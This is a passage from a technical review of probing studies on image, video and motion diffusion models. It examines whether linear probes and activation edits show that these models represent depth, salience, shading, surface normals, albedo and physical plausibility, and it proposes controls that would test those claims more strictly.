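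### Possible and impossible events in video models

Researchers have argued over a closely related claim about video models. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested whether video diffusion models distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. Their subtitle says that these models sometimes "know more than they show", because a model's activations may separate the two kinds of event even when its own videos break the laws of physics.

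Esmati and colleagues used existing test videos, so they had no generation run to record. Instead, they encoded each video into a clean latent and ran the sampler backwards to noise in 100 steps, saving activations along the way. They averaged each layer's activations over the whole video and trained a linear probe to classify it as possible or impossible. Probes on the diffusion model WAN-1.3B averaged 81.27% accuracy on two benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel. Probes on V-JEPA 2, a video network trained to predict missing content rather than to generate, reached 71.36%. A linear probe on the compressed latents stayed at 50%, which is chance. The researchers conclude that the diffusion model constructs the signal itself.

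Esmati and colleagues found the same result in three video models with different designs. Linear readouts also recovered the starting position of a thrown ball almost perfectly, and its starting speed with an $R^2$ of at least 0.88. When the team reversed the sampler in only 20 steps, the recovered noise still reproduced the video with mild quality loss, but accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. The signal therefore depends on closely following the model's own path between noise and video. On a harder benchmark, IntPhys 2, all the models scored between roughly 55% and 68%. Esmati and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational and don't claim that the models represent physical laws explicitly.

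The claim that the model *constructs* the signal rests on the chance score for the latents, but that score may reflect a limit of linear probes. Suppose a screen briefly hides part of the scene. Let $x_1$ be 1 if an object is visible before the screen comes down and 0 if it isn't, and let $x_2$ record the same after the screen lifts. The sequences (1, 1) and (0, 0) are possible, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are impossible. Under a linear score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$, the scores of the two possible sequences add up to $w_1+w_2+2b$. The scores of the two impossible ones add up to the same total, so no choice of weights can put both possible sequences above both impossible ones. The size of the change, $|x_1-x_2|$, does separate them, since it is 0 for the possible sequences and 1 for the impossible ones.

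Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, tested readouts on the latents of 360 IntPhys videos. Ghorbani divided each latent frame into a 4 by 4 grid and took the absolute change in each cell from one frame to the next. A linear readout of these changes ranked the possible video above the impossible one in 77.9% of pairs from the same scene. Adding the grid values raised this to 79.6%. None of the readouts that were linear in the latent got above 55%. Ghorbani also refitted the best readout on shuffled labels 1,000 times, and it never did as well as with the true labels.

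The information was therefore in the latents before the diffusion model processed them, but the model may still have made it much easier to read. Ghorbani's readout was right only 62.1% of the time when it was applied to each video on its own. Esmati and colleagues report 81% for the activations, although their figure also covers a second benchmark. Ghorbani accepts that the transformer may add a lot of usable information, but objects to calling it knowledge that the input lacks.

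### Reading the estimate as carefully as the activations

Most of Ghorbani's paper concerns text-to-motion models, which turn a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into six seconds of moving joints. He chose them because he could compute the relevant physics directly from the joint positions, both in the finished motion and in the model's estimate of the clean motion at each step. He expected the activations to contain physical information missing from that estimate, and hoped to use it to stop bad samples early.

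He recorded 6,000 motions from two versions of the model MDM and 3,000 from another model, MotionDiffuse, using 250 prompts. He then trained readouts to predict properties of the finished motion from what each model had computed a fifth of the way through denoising. One was dynamic balance, which is where the body's centre of mass, adjusted for its speed, lies relative to the area under the feet. Another was flight, meaning that neither foot touches the ground. Because few of these motions included real jumps, he generated 2,940 more per model from prompts about jumping and measured how fast each jumper accelerated downwards.

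To make the comparison fair, Ghorbani gave every input the same choice of readouts, linear or one of several small neural networks, and selected among them on prompts kept out of training. The readout of the estimate also received physical quantities computed from the estimated joints. The readout that combined the activations with the estimate could ignore the activations if they didn't help, so that the larger input wouldn't lower the score merely by being harder to fit. The table shows $R^2$ for MDM's 50-step version.

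| Readout, a fifth of the way through denoising | Dynamic balance | Fall rate of jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Property computed directly from the clean estimate | 0.784 | 0.152 |
| Linear probe on the clean estimate | 0.767 | 0.183 |
| Linear probe on one layer | 0.850 | 0.374 |
| Tuned readout of the clean estimate | 0.889 | 0.351 |
| Tuned readout of one layer | 0.863 | 0.427 |
| Tuned readout of both | 0.889 | 0.428 |

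Once the readouts are tuned, the activations no longer predict balance better than the estimate does. The estimate alone reaches 0.889, the layer alone does slightly worse, and using both gives no improvement. The activations' advantage in the first three rows is therefore not evidence that they contain information about balance that the estimate lacks.

Across all three models, adding a layer improved the scores for balance and flight by at most 0.01. To check that the method could detect a small gain, Ghorbani added an artificial signal to the activations, just strong enough to raise $R^2$ by 0.005 if used linearly. The readouts for balance detected this signal and improved by 0.013.

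The fall rate of jumps was different. Adding the layer raised $R^2$ from 0.351 to 0.428, a gain of 0.077 with a 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.107. The layer added more than the timing of the jump. In 92% of the frames where the finished body was falling, the early estimate already had it in the air, and the layer still helped in those frames. The gain also remained when the readout was given the prompt. As denoising continued and the estimate improved, the gain shrank to 0.043 at 40% of denoising and was below 0.02 by 60%. MDM's 1,000-step version showed a similar gain at first. MotionDiffuse showed a gain of only 0.025, which disappeared in one of two repeat fits.

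The layers also helped to tell floating bodies from falling ones in the smaller data sets, but not in the jumping-prompt data, which had many more relevant examples. Small data had also given Ghorbani a misleading result in his pilot study, where balance computed directly from the model's estimate beat the best linear probe on a layer because the probe had too few training prompts. With MDM, the probe overtook the direct calculation only somewhere between 52 and 100 prompts.

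Ghorbani's negative result depends on the readouts he tried, and a more powerful one might extract more from the activations. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it limits the information in the estimate, not in the activations. He also added the tuned readouts after seeing his first results and didn't preregister the analysis. Still, the artificial signal and the repeat fits make the balance result fairly convincing.

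The result is harder to apply to Stable Diffusion. A motion model's estimate gives joint positions directly, and a short calculation is enough to get balance from them. An image model's estimate gives colours and textures in compressed form, and recovering depth from those takes a network like MiDaS. A simple readout of the estimate could therefore fail to recover depth even if the estimate shows the layout clearly.

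### Previews from activations and from the estimate

Hong, Ge and colleagues (2025) provide the closest comparison for depth in *DiffusionBrowser*, a tool that previews a video while a diffusion model is still generating it. They generated 1,000 videos with Wan 2.1, the model family that includes WAN-1.3B, and used a separate network, DiffusionRenderer, to produce target maps of depth and other properties. They then trained linear probes and a larger four-branch decoder to predict these maps and the final colours from the activations.

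Depth also became readable early in Wan 2.1, which is a transformer. They scored it by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better and a gain of ten points means a tenth of the squared error. The linear probe scored 14.52 at step 2 of 50, 15.52 at step 5 and only 15.69 at step 10. The early plateau that Chen and colleagues found therefore isn't limited to Stable Diffusion or to U-Nets.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Hong and colleagues compared their readouts with the clean estimate. They converted the estimate into an ordinary colour video and ran two existing depth networks on it. The table gives the scores at step 5 of 50.

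| Readout | Colour | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Clean estimate, decoded by the autoencoder | 16.98 | |
| Video Depth Anything, run on the decoded estimate | | 11.64 |
| DiffusionRenderer, run on the decoded estimate | | 5.17 |
| Linear probe on activations | 17.96 | 15.52 |
| Four-branch decoder on activations | 18.03 | 16.95 |

The large gap in depth comes from an uneven comparison, because Hong and colleagues trained their own decoders on activations from these very steps, whereas the depth networks had no training on the blurry early estimates. DiffusionRenderer scored only 5.17, even though it had produced the target maps itself from the finished videos. If depth runs from 0 to 1, as this kind of score usually assumes, a uniform map of 0.5 would score at least 6.0. DiffusionRenderer's low score reflects how it handles unfamiliar input, or a mismatch in scale, more than how much depth information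 the estimate contains.

The colour comparison doesn't use depth networks, and the activations had only a brief advantage in it. The decoded estimate caught up with the four-branch decoder at step 8 of 50. On LPIPS, a measure designed to match how different two pictures look to people, the estimate was level by step 4 and ahead by step 5. Even here, only the activation readouts had been trained on early steps. The autoencoder's decoder normally receives finished latents, so a decoder trained on early clean estimates would probably do better.

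Hong and colleagues also showed both kinds of preview to 35 people, who preferred the new one 74.6% of the time for predicting the content of the final video. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, but the new preview showed depth, surface normals and base colour alongside the colour preview, while the clean estimate was shown only as a single colour video.

### A test for Stable Diffusion

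According to Ghorbani, none of the earlier studies he reviews, including Chen and colleagues', compares its probes with an equally flexible and equally tuned readout of the clean estimate. For Stable Diffusion, an easy first check would be to rerun Chen and colleagues' generations from the saved prompts and starting noise, decode the clean estimate at every step, and run TRACER and MiDaS on it. If MiDaS recovered the hotel room at step 5, the contrast between steps 5 and 11 would disappear. If it failed, the reason could still be that MiDaS has never learned to handle blurry images.

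A full test would require training new readouts on both the model's clean estimate and the layer's activations. A linear probe that reads each position separately would be a poor choice, because the estimate has only four numbers per position, while the layer has up to 1,280, which already include context from the rest of the picture. A small convolutional network could gather that context from the estimate. The researcher would train the same range of networks on the estimate, on the activations and on the two combined, then select the best network for each input using prompts kept out of training. Recording both U-Net passes would also be important, because Stable Diffusion normally runs the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and combines the results.

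The 246 training images that Chen and colleagues used are probably too few for this test. Generating and labelling several thousand more is straightforward, and repeating the test with different amounts of data would show whether any difference persists. Each prompt should have several pictures with different starting noise. The prompt "hotel room" alone suggests a floor that rises towards a distant wall, so a readout could score well using only information about the prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average depth map from both the labels and the predictions would remove credit for this typical layout and leave only the differences between pictures from the same prompt. Adding an artificial depth signal to the activations would show how small a gain the test could detect.

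The comparison matters most at steps 2 to 5. Any gain from the activations has to vanish by the end of generation, because the finished estimate decodes to the same picture that MiDaS labelled. If the activations improve on a well-trained readout of the estimate at step 2 and the advantage then fades, as it did for the fall rate of jumps, Stable Diffusion computes some of the layout before the estimate shows it. If the activations add nothing, the early probe maps contain no more information than the estimate does, but the activations hold it in a form that a single matrix can read.

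## Linear readouts of shading, surface normals and albedo

Chen and colleagues suggested that others look for lighting and texture inside Stable Diffusion, but few researchers have done so with linear probes. The evidence on shading comes mainly from one student report, and the most detailed results on surface normals come from a video model. Nobody appears to have published a linear probe for albedo in Stable Diffusion.

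### Shading in Stable Diffusion

Kulkarni and colleagues, the students who repeated the depth and salience probes, also trained a probe for shading. They ran a network called Intrinsic on their pictures to get a shading map for each. The probe had only 320 weights and used the same layer as their depth probe.

They scored it by rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from darkest to brightest in two maps and ignores how far apart the values are. At the last denoising step, the rank correlation was 0.62 for shading and 0.71 for depth. The linear correlation for shading was 0.64, or 41% of the variance explained. The unreviewed report gives conflicting linear correlations for depth, 0.74 and 0.84, so the size of the gap between shading and depth on that measure is uncertain.

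Intrinsic's labels may contain more errors than those from MiDaS, so the lower score for shading doesn't show that Stable Diffusion represents shading less clearly than depth.

A more serious problem is that a probe could score well by reading how bright the picture is. By the last step the picture is nearly finished, and its brightness is albedo times shading. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum:

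$$\log(\text{image}) = \log(\text{albedo}) + \log(\text{shading}).$$

Suppose the two terms vary independently across the picture, with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_S$. The correlation between log brightness and log shading is then

$$\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_S^2}},$$

which is 0.71 when the two vary equally. If both follow a normal distribution, the rank correlation is 0.69, already higher than the probe's 0.62. Brightness alone would match the probe even if albedo varied 1.2 times as much as shading. Real pictures won't fit these assumptions exactly, but the check is easy: correlate the brightness of each finished picture with its shading label, without using a network at all. The students don't report this comparison.

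They also don't report a control with a random-weight network, which can matter a lot. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) probed a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, for depth. The best linear probe had an average error of 0.875 metres on the trained network and about 1.07 metres on the random-weight one. The paper attributes the untrained network's score to simple correlations between position and depth. Shading probably correlates with position too, because light usually comes from above and leaves the undersides of objects dark.

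The students say shading appears at about step 3 of 15, the same as depth and salience, while Intrinsic only produced a usable shading map from the intermediate pictures at about step 10. Both figures come from looking at example pictures, because the published scores cover only the last step. The students ran Intrinsic on noisy intermediate pictures instead of decoding the clean estimate, so the seven-step gap has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' comparison for depth.

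An experiment without linear probes gives better evidence that lighting matters early in Stable Diffusion. In *PractiLight*, Erel, Dabral and colleagues (2025) took 100 pairs of images of the same scene under different lights. They ran the sampler backwards on both images to recover starting latents, then regenerated the first image while replacing some of its activations with those from the second. They measured how close the result came to the second image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing self-attention activations brought the result closer than replacing those of other layer types, and self-attention layers in the second half of the U-Net worked best.

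Erel and colleagues also looked at which positions a reflection attends to in two example scenes. Early in denoising, the attention weights were high at the light source. Later, up to about the halfway point, they shifted towards areas with similar content.

This experiment is an intervention, so it provides some evidence about what the network uses. But the two images in each pair differ only in lighting, so any activation that controls pixel brightness would transfer the change from one image to the other. The experiment therefore locates information about lighting but doesn't show that the network keeps shading separate from albedo.

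### Yes-or-no questions about two regions

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used annotated photographs instead of generated pictures with pseudo-labels. Their classifier also has a simpler task than predicting a value at every pixel. It takes two marked regions of a photograph and makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether one is the shadow of the other.

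To get features for a photograph, they encoded it into a latent, added noise at a chosen level and ran the U-Net once with an empty prompt. They repeated this with eight different noise arrays and averaged the activations. Then they enlarged the activations to the size of the photograph and averaged them over each region, which gives one vector for region A, $v_A$, and one for region B, $v_B$. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which answers yes when $w^{T}x + b$ is positive. Its input $x$ depends on the question:

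$$x = v_A - v_B \quad\text{or}\quad x = |v_A - v_B| .$$

The plain difference is for questions where the order matters, such as which region is farther away. The element-wise absolute difference is for questions where swapping A and B does not change the answer.

For each question, they trained on 400 images and used another 100 to choose the layer, the noise level and one classifier setting. They then scored that combination on up to 1,000 further images, so the search didn't inflate the final scores. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random "yes" pair gets a higher value than a random "no" pair, so random guessing scores 50%.

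| Question | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN | Best noise level for Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A farther away than B? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 | 60 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 | 360 |
| Are they an object and its shadow? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 | 160 |
| Does B support A? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 | 120 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 160 |
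| Are they parts of one object, separated by something in front? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 | 180 |
| Are they the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 20 |

DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, OpenCLIP learned by matching images with captions, and VQGAN is an older image generator. Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 perform about equally well. Zhan and colleagues identify Stable Diffusion's weak points as material and occlusion, where the task is to recognise that separated regions belong to the same object. In one failure, the classifier didn't recognise that two regions were both fabric, and in another it didn't connect two visible parts of a sofa. None of the other networks beat Stable Diffusion on either property.

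The two questions about planes are the most informative here about surface direction. Two pieces of one floor usually share a texture and colour, so a classifier can recognise them as one plane without knowing which way the floor faces. Similar appearance is much less help in deciding whether a tabletop is perpendicular to a wall. OpenCLIP's score drops from 92.3 on the same-plane question to 71.8 on the perpendicular-plane question, while Stable Diffusion's drops only to 86.0. That 14-point lead is decent evidence that Stable Diffusion's activations contain some information about surface orientation.

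The shadow score is harder to interpret because an object usually touches its shadow or lies close to it, so picking the nearest shadow would often be right. Neighbouring regions also tend to have similar features, which the absolute difference would pick up. Even VQGAN reaches 89.0, and the test set has only 160 images. The only baseline is a coin flip, so it is unclear how much of the 95.4 depends on lighting. A similar doubt applies to support, since the supporting object is usually lower in the frame.

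The best features for every question came from the second of the four stages in the second half of the U-Net. Chen and colleagues' lowest published depth errors also came from layers in that stage. The best noise level varied more between questions. Under Stable Diffusion's published schedule, the latent is about 98% signal at the best level for material, but only about 49% at the best level for the same-plane question. This makes sense if the classifier recognises fabric or glass from fine texture, which noise destroys first. These levels don't show when each property appears during generation, because Zhan and colleagues started from finished photographs.

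### Why a correct answer is easier than a map

A score of 99.6 for depth looks far better than the student project's correlation of 0.74 or 0.84, but the two tasks differ a great deal in difficulty. With the plain difference as input, the classifier computes

$$w^{T}(v_A - v_B) = w^{T}v_A - w^{T}v_B .$$

It scores each region along one direction in activation space, then compares the scores. This resembles a linear depth probe, except that only the order of the scores has to be right. In the picture of the red mug, the table edge is at 0.5 metres, the mug at 1 and the wall at 4. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 preserve this order, so they would answer every question correctly, even though as depths they would place the mug midway between the table edge and the wall.

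Zhan and colleagues also left out ambiguous pairs. For the depth question, they kept a pair only if one region was, on average, at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, because people find smaller differences hard to judge. For perpendicular planes, they labelled a pair "yes" if the angle was between 85 and 95 degrees and "no" if it was less than 60 or more than 120. A depth map has to be accurate at every pixel, including in the ambiguous cases they left out.

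The annotations also help because they provide the exact boundary between the mug and the wall. Averaging over the mug then removes most of the noise in individual positions. A per-pixel probe has to predict the outline without these annotations.

Taking the absolute difference also makes the readout nonlinear in the activations. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for surfaces that face left and 0 for surfaces that face the camera. The absolute difference between two regions is 0 when they face the same way and 1 when they don't. A classifier can use this to detect whether two surfaces face the same way, but not which way either one faces. The perpendicular-plane result therefore concerns the relation between two surfaces, while a normal map requires the direction of each.

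In an appendix, Zhan and colleagues predicted per-pixel depth from frozen Stable Diffusion features, using a small convolutional network instead of a linear probe. They trained and tested it on NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs with measured depth. The network put 80.8% of pixels within 25% of the true depth, compared with 51.0% for the same network on ResNet-50 features. Using measured depth removes the worry that the probe merely learned to imitate MiDaS. However, a convolutional network can combine neighbouring positions, and the comparison with ResNet-50 doesn't show how an untrained U-Net would do.

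### Normals and base colour in a video model

If a linear probe predicts surface normals well, the activations at each position must already contain the direction of the surface, or something that correlates with it, because the probe can't compare the depths of neighbouring positions. In *Generative Models*, Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023) report limited success with a linear probe on Stable Diffusion, which had a mean angular error of about 28 degrees.

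Hong and colleagues studied normals in more detail in their work on previews, using the video transformer Wan 2.1. Their 1,000 videos came from prompts in 40 categories, ranging from pets to abstract scenes. DiffusionRenderer provided the target maps for depth, normals, base colour (essentially albedo), roughness and metallicity. They trained a separate linear probe for each of the model's 30 blocks at each denoising step they tested. Most probes minimised squared error, but those for normals minimised one minus the cosine of the angle between the predicted and target directions.

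The scores for depth, normals and base colour levelled off between about steps 5 and 15 of 50, and between blocks 10 and 20. The score for the full colours of the video kept rising at later steps and blocks. The table gives the mean squared errors of the linear probes early in denoising.

| Property | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Fall from step 2 to step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full colour | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 65% |
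| Base colour | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 36% |
| Depth | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 25% |
| Normals | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 24% |
| Roughness | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.038 | 10% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the model settles geometry earlier than full colour. This fits their results, since the depth and normal probes were already close to their later scores at step 2. But a probe's score can also stay flat because the probe never learns much. The roughness score changes least of all, and it would be odd if the model settled the roughness of every surface before the surfaces' positions. The roughness probe may be predicting little more than an average. Telling the two cases apart would require the error from predicting an average map for each property, which Hong and colleagues don't report.

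The results across blocks are more convincing. In the last block, depth and normals become harder to read while full colour becomes easier. If the probes were estimating geometry from colour, their scores for depth and normals should have improved too. The middle of the network therefore seems to contain geometric information in a form that the last layers partly discard. Hong and colleagues suggest that those layers mainly refine appearance.

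For base colour, the early plateau is weak evidence, because a probe that simply copied the video's full colours would produce the same pattern. Its error would fall quickly while the colours were still blurry, then level off at the difference between lit and unlit colour, however sharp the picture became. The missing comparison is the error of the finished video itself, scored as a prediction of base colour. A probe with a lower error than this would have removed some of the lighting.

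The labels also add some uncertainty. *F-RNG* (2026), which builds on DiffusionRenderer, describes it as a fine-tuned diffusion model that generates each property map from the input video. Wan 2.1 and DiffusionRenderer, which labelled its videos, could therefore share biases learned from similar training data, and a probe would score higher for reproducing them. Hong and colleagues show a case where DiffusionRenderer got the geometry wrong and their larger decoder produced a more plausible result, so the decoder doesn't copy every error. They also used that decoder to steer generation, with mixed success.

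### Albedo

The region-pair protocol doesn't supply the missing evidence on albedo in Stable Diffusion, because its material task tests only whether two surfaces are made of the same material, such as fabric or glass. A red curtain and a blue sofa can both be fabric but have different albedos.

Prompting Stable Diffusion for an albedo map doesn't reliably produce an image without shading. *DreamMat* (2024) added "diffuse albedo maps" to the prompt of a depth-conditioned version, and the results still contained shading. The paper attributes this to weak guidance from the text and a lack of albedo maps in the training data. The model's activations could still separate albedo from shading when it generates an ordinary scene.

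Testing for albedo and shading is harder than testing for depth. A laser scanner can measure depth directly, but a camera records only the product of albedo and shading, and many different combinations give the same product. Du and colleagues note that labelled albedo and shading are hard to find, so researchers usually take their labels from a model that estimates the two.

One way to guess whether a change in an image comes from albedo or shading dates back to Edwin Land's work in 1959. *Intrinsic Image Decomposition using Paradigms* (2020) explains that methods of this kind assume albedo changes sharply or not at all, while shading changes only gradually. On the side of the mug, the red dims slowly towards the right, so the method correctly assigns the change to shading.

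The method fails at the edge of the mug's shadow on the table. Suppose the wood has an albedo of 0.5 everywhere, and the shading falls from 0.8 in the light to 0.3 in the shadow. The pixel values then drop abruptly from 0.40 to 0.15. The method treats this drop as a change in albedo, so it keeps the shading at 0.8 and gives the shadowed wood an albedo of about 0.19.

*Paradigms* trains a decomposition procedure on artificial samples of albedo and shading, which are based on assumptions about what each should look like. Du and colleagues used this procedure to label albedo and shading for their adapters, so a readout's agreement with those labels may partly reflect the same assumptions.

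Because of the same problem, albedo and shading don't provide two independent tests. If a labelling model makes the shading 25% too bright, the albedo has to be 20% too dark for their product to match the image. *Albedo Estimation via Latent Bridge Matching* (2026) found this dependence when it gave an albedo estimator a predicted shading map as extra input. The albedo improved only when the shading came from one of the better estimators. Surface normals as extra input didn't help.

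Intrinsic decomposition can be undefined for materials such as fur, which is one reason *F-RNG* uses DiffusionRenderer's maps only as guidance. *DANTE-W* (2026) describes the assumptions behind existing methods as too weak to separate albedo fully from lighting. Scoring albedo is also a problem. *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024) reports that the metric it used favours odd colours and can give an undeservedly good score to an albedo map reduced to a few flat colours.

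Ignoring overall brightness can avoid some of the ambiguity. *Shedding Light* (2026), a lighting benchmark for image generators, has models draw reference objects whose shading indicates where the light comes from. The albedo of these objects is unknown, so their overall brightness can't be attributed to the light. The benchmark therefore divides out the overall brightness and compares only how the light varies with direction. A shading probe could be scored similarly, by removing each object's overall brightness, though colours and patterns within an object would still interfere.

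Another option is to keep the scene fixed and move the lamp. Albedo should stay the same while shading changes, so the output of a probe that reads ordinary colour would change with the lighting. Image pairs like those of Erel and colleagues would suit this test, which doesn't require knowing the true albedo. *Latent Intrinsics* made this comparison with Intrinsic Diffusion, an albedo estimator trained on computer graphics, and found that the estimator's albedo maps shifted noticeably with the lighting. A linear probe trained on such maps as labels would learn some of the lighting along with the albedo.

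## Editing the depth and foreground representation during generation

Chen and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion uses the depth and foreground information that their probes decoded. They edited the activations partway through generation and checked whether the final image changed to match the edit.

### The procedure

They made five target masks for each of the 371 test pictures. Each target was TRACER's mask of the salient object, shifted by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. For depth, they shifted the whole MiDaS map in the same way and filled the empty strips with the values at the map's edge. If the picture shows our red mug on its table, the salience target moves only the mug and doesn't specify what happens to the table, while the depth target moves the mug, the table and the wall together.

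The edit then runs as follows:

1. Restart the generation with the same prompt, starting noise, random seed and network weights.
2. Stop at a chosen self-attention layer, just before it passes its activation on.
3. Apply the frozen probe for that layer and denoising step, and compute the loss between its output and the shifted target.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, and change the activation to lower the loss. Repeat until the probe's output matches the target.
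5. Put the changed activation in place of the original and let the network continue to the next chosen layer.

Chen and colleagues edited the salience representation in the nine self-attention layers in the second half of the U-Net during the first five of 15 steps, for a total of 45 edits per picture. They edited the depth representation in all 16 self-attention layers during the first three steps, for a total of 48 edits, because this worked better than editing fewer layers. The remaining steps run without edits but start from a latent that the earlier edits have altered.

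Chen and colleagues used a preliminary study to choose how many steps to edit. The salience edit became effective once it covered the first five steps, and the depth edit once it covered the first three. Editing more steps made almost no difference. This fits the early rise in the probe scores, and the researchers say that edits late in denoising can't effectively move the foreground object.

### What the gradient does to an activation

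For a linear probe, the gradient has a simple form. Take one cell of a layer with activation $a$, and let $w$ be the weights of the depth probe. The probe predicts $w \cdot a$, the target is $d'$, and the error is $e = w\cdot a - d'$. When the error is small, the Huber loss is $e^2/2$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = e\,w .$$

For larger errors, the loss caps the size of the factor $e$, but the direction is still $w$. Similarly, the gradient of the cross-entropy for the salience probe is $(p-m')\,w$, where $w$ is now the difference between the probe's "salient" and "background" columns, $p$ is the predicted probability that the cell is salient, and $m'$ is the target (1 or 0). Enlarging the grid to 512 pixels mixes the errors of neighbouring pixels, which again changes only the factor multiplying $w$.

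The direction $w$ is also the most economical one. Any change to $a$ consists of a part along $w$ and a part at right angles to it, and the second part makes the change larger without affecting the probe. The smallest change that brings the prediction to $d'$ is therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{d' - w\cdot a}{\|w\|^2}\,w .$$

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per position, the probe's weights are $w = (3, 1)$, and a patch of wall has the activation $(0.05, 0.10)$. The probe predicts $0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25$, which is the wall's inverse depth. To place the mug there, the prediction has to rise by 0.75, to 1. The squared length of $w$ is 10, so the smallest sufficient change is $(0.75/10) \times (3, 1) = (0.225, 0.075)$. The new activation is $(0.275, 0.175)$, for which the probe predicts $0.825 + 0.175 = 1$.

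With a step size of 0.05, each step of ordinary gradient descent halves the remaining error, so the prediction goes from 0.25 to 0.625, then to 0.8125, and so on towards 1.

Chen and colleagues used Adam instead, which divides each coordinate's average gradient by the typical size of that coordinate's gradient. In this problem, the gradient of coordinate $j$ is always $w_j$ times a number shared by all the coordinates of the cell. The division therefore cancels the size of $w_j$ but keeps its sign. Every coordinate of the cell moves by the same distance, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. In the example, Adam moves the activation along $(1,1)$ instead of $(3,1)$ and ends near $(0.2375, 0.2875)$, where the probe also predicts 1.

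The two results differ in what else they change. If the combination $-a_1 + 3a_2$ encoded how sharp the patch should be, the smallest change would leave it at its original value of 0.25, but Adam's would raise it to 0.625, making the patch both nearer and sharper. The increase in sharpness wouldn't affect the depth probe's output, because the combination's weights are at right angles to the probe's.

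In a real layer, the side effect would be considerable. If the 1,280 weights of a probe follow a normal distribution, Adam's direction makes an angle of about 37 degrees with $w$. The component of the edit perpendicular to $w$, which doesn't change the probe's output, is then about three quarters as long as the component along $w$. So even if the picture changes exactly as intended, this doesn't show that the probe's direction caused the change.

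Adam also spreads the edit across the picture. Its first step changes every cell by the same amount, however small the error there. In the salience edit, cells that the probe already classifies correctly keep changing, because cross-entropy continues to fall as the probe becomes more confident.

### How closely the pictures followed the targets

The 371 test pictures with five targets each gave 1,855 edited pictures per property, although one of the published counts for salience is 1,851. Chen and colleagues ran TRACER and MiDaS on the edited pictures and compared the output with the targets. As a baseline, they made the same comparison for the unedited pictures. An edit that satisfied the probe without affecting the picture would therefore have scored no better than the baseline.

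| Median score | Unedited picture | Edited picture |
|---|---|---|
| Salience (Dice, higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Depth (RMSE, lower is better) | 1.02 | 0.63 |

A Dice coefficient of 0.69 is a clear improvement but well short of a perfect match. A typical target is about 148 pixels diagonally from the original position. For a round object 340 pixels across, a score of 0.69 would mean it stopped 83 pixels short of its target, covering less than half the distance. The objects may have moved further than that, because any change in their outline also lowers the score. The probes are also imperfect guides, scoring only about 0.84 against TRACER's masks at step 5.

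Depth followed its target more closely. Its median error of 0.63 isn't far above the probes' average error of 0.53 at step 5, and the square of that median is 38% of the squared baseline error.

Neither score measures whether an edited picture still looks realistic or matches its prompt. Chen and colleagues show examples in which the object has moved but is still recognisable as the same kind of thing. They also shifted a mask in small steps and generated a new picture at each step, keeping the prompt, starting noise and seed the same. Played in order, the pictures show a motorbike moving across the scene. They made similar sequences from prompts about container plants and a leather shoulder bag. The sequences suggest that the object's position follows the edit gradually instead of jumping between a few places, but they are selected examples, and Chen and colleagues did not score them.

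### The case for a random edit

The comparison with unedited pictures shows that the edit has an effect. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the edit with one of equal size in a random direction, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the effect depends on the direction the probe found.

Arbitrary damage to the activations probably doesn't explain the scores. If an edit only scrambled the layout, the network might produce a typical composition with an object near the centre, which would match the off-centre targets no better than the original picture does. Damage wouldn't explain the depth result either, because a featureless depth map would have an error about as large as the spread of the MiDaS labels, which is probably at least 0.95.

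The more serious alternative is that the shape of the edit matters and its direction doesn't. The gradient at every cell is a multiple of the same vector, so the complete change to a layer is

$$\Delta_i = s_i\,v ,$$

where $s_i$ is a single number for cell $i$, and $v$ is the same vector for every cell. With Adam, $v$ consists of the signs of the probe's weights. The edit therefore paints a pattern $s$, shaped by the target mask, into the activation. A mug-shaped disturbance might attract a mug whatever the vector $v$ is, since the network has to turn the disturbance into something and the prompt asks for a mug.

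A suitable control would keep the pattern $s$ and replace $v$ with a vector of random signs. This edit would have the same size and shape in the picture, but in a layer with 1,280 numbers per position, it would typically change the probe's prediction by only about 4% as much as the original edit. If the mug still moved, the edit's shape would be responsible, and otherwise its direction would be. A third version with $v = w$, the probe's exact weights, would show whether Adam's side effects contribute.

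### Salience, depth or simply position

It is also unclear which property each edit changes. Moving a mug to the right moves both the salient region and the near region, so a depth edit that worked entirely by changing salience could still produce a low depth error. The reverse is also possible. Chen and colleagues don't report how the depth edit changed the salience masks, how the salience edit changed the depth maps, or how similar the two probes' directions are.

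Their experiment with a second object comes closest to separating depth from foreground. They copied the depth map of a salient object, pasted it elsewhere in the same depth map, and edited the activations to match. A second object appeared at that position in the generated picture. They then moved the pasted copy further back in stages, keeping it a separate object, and the new object appeared to recede. If the edit could only mark a region as foreground or background, it shouldn't produce intermediate distances.

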